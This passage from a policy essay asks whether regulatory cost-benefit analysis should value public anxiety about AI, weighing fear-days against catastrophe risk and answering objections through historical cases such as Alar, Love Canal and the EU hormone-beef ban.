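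An agency should be suspicious of how easy these thresholds look to meet. With 270 million adults, almost any rule passes if the analyst assumes a tiny effect on each of them, and no ordinary survey could show whether that assumption was right. Preventing 2 million fear-days a year means lowering the average adult's chance of being fearful on a given day by about 0.002 percentage points. The margin of error in Pew's survey of 3,488 people was 1.8 points, roughly 900 times as large. A drop of 1.8 points, if a survey could detect it, would be worth about $89 billion a year at $50 per fear-day. Surveys before and after the rule could detect only a very large change in public fear. To find smaller effects, researchers would have to follow the people a rule affects most, such as workers in one industry, and compare them with similar people it doesn't affect.

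### Adding catastrophe

The balance changes if a rule might prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a rule lowers by one in a million the yearly chance that AI kills everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, and so avoids 340 expected deaths a year. At $13 million per statistical life, close to what US health and transport agencies have used in recent years, the benefit is $4.4 billion a year, or $13 per American. The rule would have to prevent 88 million fear-days a year, about one for every three adults, for the relief from fear to be worth as much.

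If a $100 million rule had this effect, preventing the expected deaths would alone be worth 44 times its cost, and measuring fear would be a waste of money. The rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance by only one in 44 million. Fear starts to matter when the agency's estimate of the reduction is smaller than that, as the table shows for the same rule.

| Cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided | Value of those deaths | Fear-days still needed to break even |
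|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 340 | $4.4 billion | None |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | $44 million | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.34 | $4.4 million | 1.9 million |
| Zero, or no estimate | None counted | $0 | 2 million |

The death figures probably understate the cost of a catastrophe. They leave out everyone living abroad and everyone who would have been born later. They also put the same value on the end of a whole society as on 340 million separate accidental deaths.

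The bottom row may be the most realistic, because an agency has no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability and may well decline to give one. The assessment would then put a monetary value on people's fear of extinction but not on extinction itself, and a reader might conclude that the agency thought the danger imaginary. In that case, the agency should print the one-in-44-million threshold next to the fear figure, so that readers can judge whether the rule is likely to reduce the risk by that much.

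Gibson and Tang recommend caution where the potential harm is this large. They also suggest treating a regulation as a real option, an investment that its owner can expand, delay or abandon as evidence comes in. Surveys of fear would suit that approach because an agency could repeat them after a rule takes effect and revise its forecast.

Fear can also count against a safety rule. Suppose the government required AI companies to publish every serious incident, and the extra scrutiny lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in ten million. The expected deaths avoided would be worth $442 million a year. But the reports would be alarming, and if they gave one adult in 30 an extra day of fear each year, the cost of that fear would cancel the benefit.

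## Objections to counting AI anxiety, and the replies

### Mistaken fears

Many technocrats would say that a government shouldn't spend money relieving fears that rest on mistakes. Adler answers with two imaginary people. Jim is terrified during a bumpy flight that is in no danger of crashing. A false diagnosis has convinced June that she has a serious disease. June had good reason to trust her doctor, while Jim merely misread the turbulence, but both suffer, and learning later that they were safe doesn't undo that suffering. Adler therefore treats a mistaken fear as just as harmful as a fear of a real danger.

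The legal scholar Chang (2004), in *Risk Regulation, Endogenous Public Concerns, and the Hormones Dispute*, discusses a view of the economist John Harsanyi that suggests a possible rejoinder. Harsanyi thought that policy should satisfy people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the facts and reasoned carefully. People who found out that the government had spent millions protecting them from a nonexistent risk might wish it had used the money to save lives elsewhere. That is a good reason not to pay for the protection for the sake of safety. But a fully informed Jim would still prefer not to be terrified, so his relief would be worth something.

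It is also hard to say who is mistaken about AI catastrophe. Chang's example is the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Studies had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. Consumers could know this and still worry that some farmers would misuse them, a risk that nobody had assessed. Similarly, someone can accept that today's chatbots passed their safety tests and still fear what later systems will do.

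AI researchers also disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, quote a 2023 warning by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, that a superintelligent AI could drive humanity extinct because it was competent and had the wrong goals. They also cite an essay from the same year in which Blake Richards and colleagues called AI's existential risk an illusion. The argument has continued since. A person who is certain that AI will kill everyone, or certain that it can't, may well be overconfident, but an agency has no settled answer with which to correct either.

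Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to treating such fears as errors. They argue that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their cultural worldviews, so a fear that Sunstein would call irrational may express a view of how society ought to be. If so, expert cost-benefit analysis detaches the law from popular ideas of a good society as well as correcting factual mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that anyone genuinely committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss these perceptions of risk.

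This is a problem for Adler as well as for Sunstein. Suppose a woman dreads the use of AI in welfare offices because she thinks only a human being should judge another's need. Pricing her dread at $50 a day leaves out that conviction, and a sedative would end the dread without answering her objection. Adler's method doesn't measure convictions, and probably shouldn't. If agencies valued convictions by the distress that went with them, the most easily upset people would have the most say. Elections and public consultations seem better suited to debating such convictions. Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that it protects the law from a divisive and illiberal kind of politics.

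### Whether regulation calms anyone

If a hazard has no effect on how frightened people are, they stay just as frightened after a rule removes it, so Adler's method credits the rule with no reduction in fear. The dispute is therefore about how often hazards have no effect on fear.

People may have a fairly constant stock of worry that moves from one subject to the next. Chang quotes a British butcher interviewed in 1996, when mad cow disease was in all the papers. The butcher said that two weeks earlier all anyone talked about was the hormones in American beef, and now nobody cared about them. If customers had swapped one fear for another, a ban on hormones would have reduced their total anxiety very little.

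The history of Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, is harder to reconcile with the idea that people have a constant amount of worry. Americans had eaten treated apples for about twenty years with little concern before a television report in 1989 linked Alar to cancer in children. The publicity caused new alarm, even though the apples had not changed. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food within months, and parents no longer had to worry about it in the apples they bought. A ban in the 1970s would have relieved almost nobody at the time, though it would have prevented the scare of 1989. To credit a rule with preventing a scare like this, an agency has to forecast news coverage.

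The evidence conflicts on whether restarting Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in 1985 increased distress among people living nearby. Researchers who followed mothers of young children near the plant found more psychological symptoms after the restart than before, but other research found no clear increase. If the restart made little difference, perhaps because the accident had already caused the distress, keeping the reactor shut would have spared the neighbours little.

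For AI, the most relevant evidence is about what people expect to feel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Of these, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI technologies, up from 62% in the 2022/23 survey. The figure was 65% for procedures for appealing against decisions made by AI, and 61% for information about how AI systems reached decisions about them.

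These are large numbers, but they don't measure anxiety. Someone who never worries about AI can truthfully say that a law would make him more comfortable with it, but the law can't reduce his fear-days because he has none. The respondents were also predicting their own reactions, and people who welcome the idea of regulation may barely notice the regulation itself.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that attitudes can change quickly. The share of people concerned about the use of AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59% between the two surveys. If a rule introduced in that period had slowed the rise, it could still have appeared to fail without a comparison group, because concern would have been higher at the end than at the start.

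Regulation would probably relieve some fears of AI more than others. If a government banned automated decisions on welfare claims, claimants would know that a person was going to read their forms, and could stop worrying about the machine. Fear of extinction seems the most urgent to relieve, but it may be among the hardest. A national safety law would give much less comfort, because companies abroad could still build the systems people fear, and even a law that halved the danger would leave people with a danger to worry about.

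The visibility of a safety measure also affects public fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that the sound of mounted police at night calms people more than squad cars do, although the cars may catch more criminals. They suspect that other visible measures, such as a police officer at the door of every college building, frighten people more by reminding them of the threat. Nobody can tell from first principles whether an AI safety inspector would calm people or frighten them.

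### Informing people instead

Sunstein advises trying information first. If people are afraid because they overestimate a danger, correcting their mistake may cost far less than removing the danger. He thinks government should regulate only if the fear persists and regulation would end it fairly cheaply. Adler does not object to comparing information with regulation. He would assess an information campaign as one more option, with its own costs and forecast of fear-days.

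The policy with the lowest cost per fear-day prevented isn't always the best one. Suppose a $10 million campaign would prevent 500,000 fear-days and a $100 million rule would prevent 3 million. The campaign costs $20 per fear-day prevented, and the rule costs about $33. But at Adler's illustrative value of $50 per fear-day, the campaign's net benefit is $15 million and the rule's is $50 million, so an agency that could choose only one should choose the rule.

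Attempts to reassure the public have also often failed. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, the local health department published studies that found little evidence of harm. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe a mother who looked at the sheet of numbers and began to cry, taking the numbers as proof of why her three children were ill. The EPA's statements that Alar was unlikely to give anyone cancer did little to reduce the demand for action. Discussing a small risk can make people more concerned about it, even when most of the discussion is reassuring, because it helps them picture the harm.

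Even well-informed people may stay frightened. Chang cites experiments in which researchers told participants their chance of an electric shock and measured signs of stress such as heart rate. These signs did not vary with the probability. The participants knew the odds, so an information campaign would have had no factual error to correct.

AI poses a further difficulty because the truth may not be reassuring. An honest leaflet about AI and unfair credit scores might well calm people by telling them how to appeal, but one about catastrophe would have to say that experts disagree and that some of them think extinction is a real possibility. Many readers who had never thought about the subject would be more anxious afterwards. Under Adler's method, their anxiety would count as a cost of the leaflet, to be weighed against any good it did, such as helping voters judge what the government was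 doing.

If public fear remains high after an information campaign, Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest looking for something close to a placebo, a cheap, highly visible measure that people believe in even if it does little to reduce the risk. This recommendation is dangerous when applied to AI. An official "safe AI" seal with no real testing behind it might spare people millions of fear-days, but it would also encourage them to trust their money or medical care to systems that don't deserve that trust. The assessment should count that harm along with the relief, as well as the fear that would return, probably stronger, once a newspaper revealed the lack of testing.

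### Rewarding alarm

Chang accepts that fear is a social cost, even when experts consider it unfounded. He objects that fear is "endogenous", meaning that policy affects how much of it there is. If governments regulate whenever enough people are afraid, anyone who wants a regulation has a reason to frighten people. A company might do it to get a competitor's product banned, and campaigners might do it because they are frightened themselves and want allies. The extra fear harms the public rather than the people who spread it.

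A rule can therefore look worthwhile once a scare has begun and still be a mistake as a general policy. Suppose a scare would cause 10 million fear-days, worth $500 million at $50 each. A $300 million rule would remove 8 million of them and have no other benefit. The total cost to society would then be $400 million, with $300 million for the rule and $100 million for the remaining fear-days, so regulating would save $100 million. But if a reputation for regulating in such cases makes scares more than 25% more frequent, the government would do better to commit to ignoring them.

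Chang doesn't expect regulators to work out this effect case by case, so he proposes a simpler test: a government should respond to public fear only if a scientific risk assessment supports it. Fears supported by evidence are less likely to be created by interest groups and more likely to last, so relieving them is more likely to be worth the cost. The World Trade Organization applied such a test when it ruled against the European hormone ban. Europe kept the ban, and the United States retaliated with tariffs worth $116.8 million a year.

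Adler replies that legislators already respond to fear, so people already have an incentive to spread it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein collect cases that support him. Alarm over Love Canal contributed to new legislation on abandoned waste sites, in which legislators gave little attention to the likely health benefits. Florida enacted a law about sharks after a summer of shark stories in 2001, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. Pricing fear separately at least limits how much alarm can influence policy. This reply is good where legislators would otherwise act on the panic. It is weaker where an agency would have ignored the public, because counting fear then creates a new incentive to spread it.

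People disagree about whether anyone is manufacturing fear of AI. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe a "technopanic", an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. They say that journalists compete to publish the most outlandish claims and that frightening rhetoric pushes policymakers towards rules that could stifle useful inventions. But they grant that AI systems can pose real threats and that many critics raise their concerns calmly. Others allege regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that some heads of AI companies stood to profit from rules that would protect them from start-ups, much as bootleggers profited from Prohibition.

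Others say that the warnings are sincere and the danger justifies the alarm. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an end to all large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. It is hard to see which AI company would profit from that. When he published a despairing essay on April Fools' Day in 2022, a colleague explained that it was an honest statement of his views.

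Chang's argument still applies to sincere people, though, because they also gain influence by frightening others. But a financial interest doesn't show that a warning is false. Companies that sell AI also benefit from public calm, since frightened customers buy less and frightened voters ask for more regulation. An agency can't determine how dangerous AI is by asking who benefits from the answer.

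Chang's test is of limited help with AI catastrophe. He regards a study that finds no danger as much stronger evidence against regulating than the absence of a study, and no study could yet rule out an AI catastrophe. A provision in the trade agreement behind the hormones case might fit better. It lets a government act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as the government looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. An AI agency could similarly count public fear of catastrophe for a few years while it funded research on the risk, then stop counting fears that the research failed to support. Chang would be most suspicious of a rule against foreign AI products, because domestic companies would gain from it and foreign companies would have little political influence to resist it.

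### Distress or opposition

People who tell a pollster that AI terrifies them may just want the government to stop it. The Supreme Court raised this worry about the neighbours of Three Mile Island. The sociologists William Freudenburg and Timothy Jones later tested it by surveying people who lived near a nuclear plant, and found no correlation between opposition to nuclear power and psychological distress. If people had been reporting distress as a form of protest, opponents should have reported more of it than other residents did.

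The result is encouraging for Adler, but it comes from one survey about one technology, and those residents had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Once an agency announces that it will count fear, opponents of AI have a reason to overstate their anxiety and enthusiasts have a reason to understate theirs.

A similar study of AI would need to measure distress and opinion separately. The interviewer should ask about sleep, tension and worry before mentioning AI, so that respondents have no reason to tailor their answers to a policy argument, and leave questions about what the government should do until the end. Researchers could check a smaller group's answers against evidence that is harder to fake, such as heart rate or visits to a doctor. It would also help to interview the same people again after a prominent AI incident, because worse sleep without a change in their opinion of AI would suggest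 more than opposition to it.

Even if opposition to AI and distress were correlated, this wouldn't prove that people invented the distress, because people who are afraid of something usually want it gone. Stronger evidence of invention would be opponents of AI who say they are in constant distress but show no sign of it on the general questions. An analyst could leave their reported fear of AI out of the count.

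### Anxiety that regulation causes

An agency that counts the fear a rule removes must also count any fear the rule creates. Chang warns that regulation lends credibility to a fear, since people reasonably assume that governments don't restrict harmless things. A ban can also prolong the fear by stopping people from getting used to the product. Driverless cars are a likely example. In both of the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys, people's concerns about them outweighed the benefits they saw. If the government banned the cars, nervous passengers couldn't take the few uneventful rides that might calm them.

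Disclosure rules can frighten people more directly, as in the earlier example of incident reports, but that doesn't mean an agency should withhold information. A warning that a chatbot gives unreliable medical advice may worry its users but also prevent some of them from needing hospital treatment. The assessment should include both effects.

Restrictions on AI can also make people afraid of falling behind. Employees may worry that their company will lose business to rivals in countries with looser rules, and others may fear that a hostile government will build the most powerful systems first. These fears may be exaggerated, but so may the fear of AI, and Adler's answer about Jim and June applies equally to both. Suppose a pause in AI development would cost $200 million a year and spare people 5 million fear-days. At $50 per fear-day, the relief would be worth $250 million, enough to justify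 the pause by itself. If the pause also caused 2 million fear-days among people who worry about a foreign lead, the net relief would be worth only $150 million, and the pause would need some other benefit to justify its cost.
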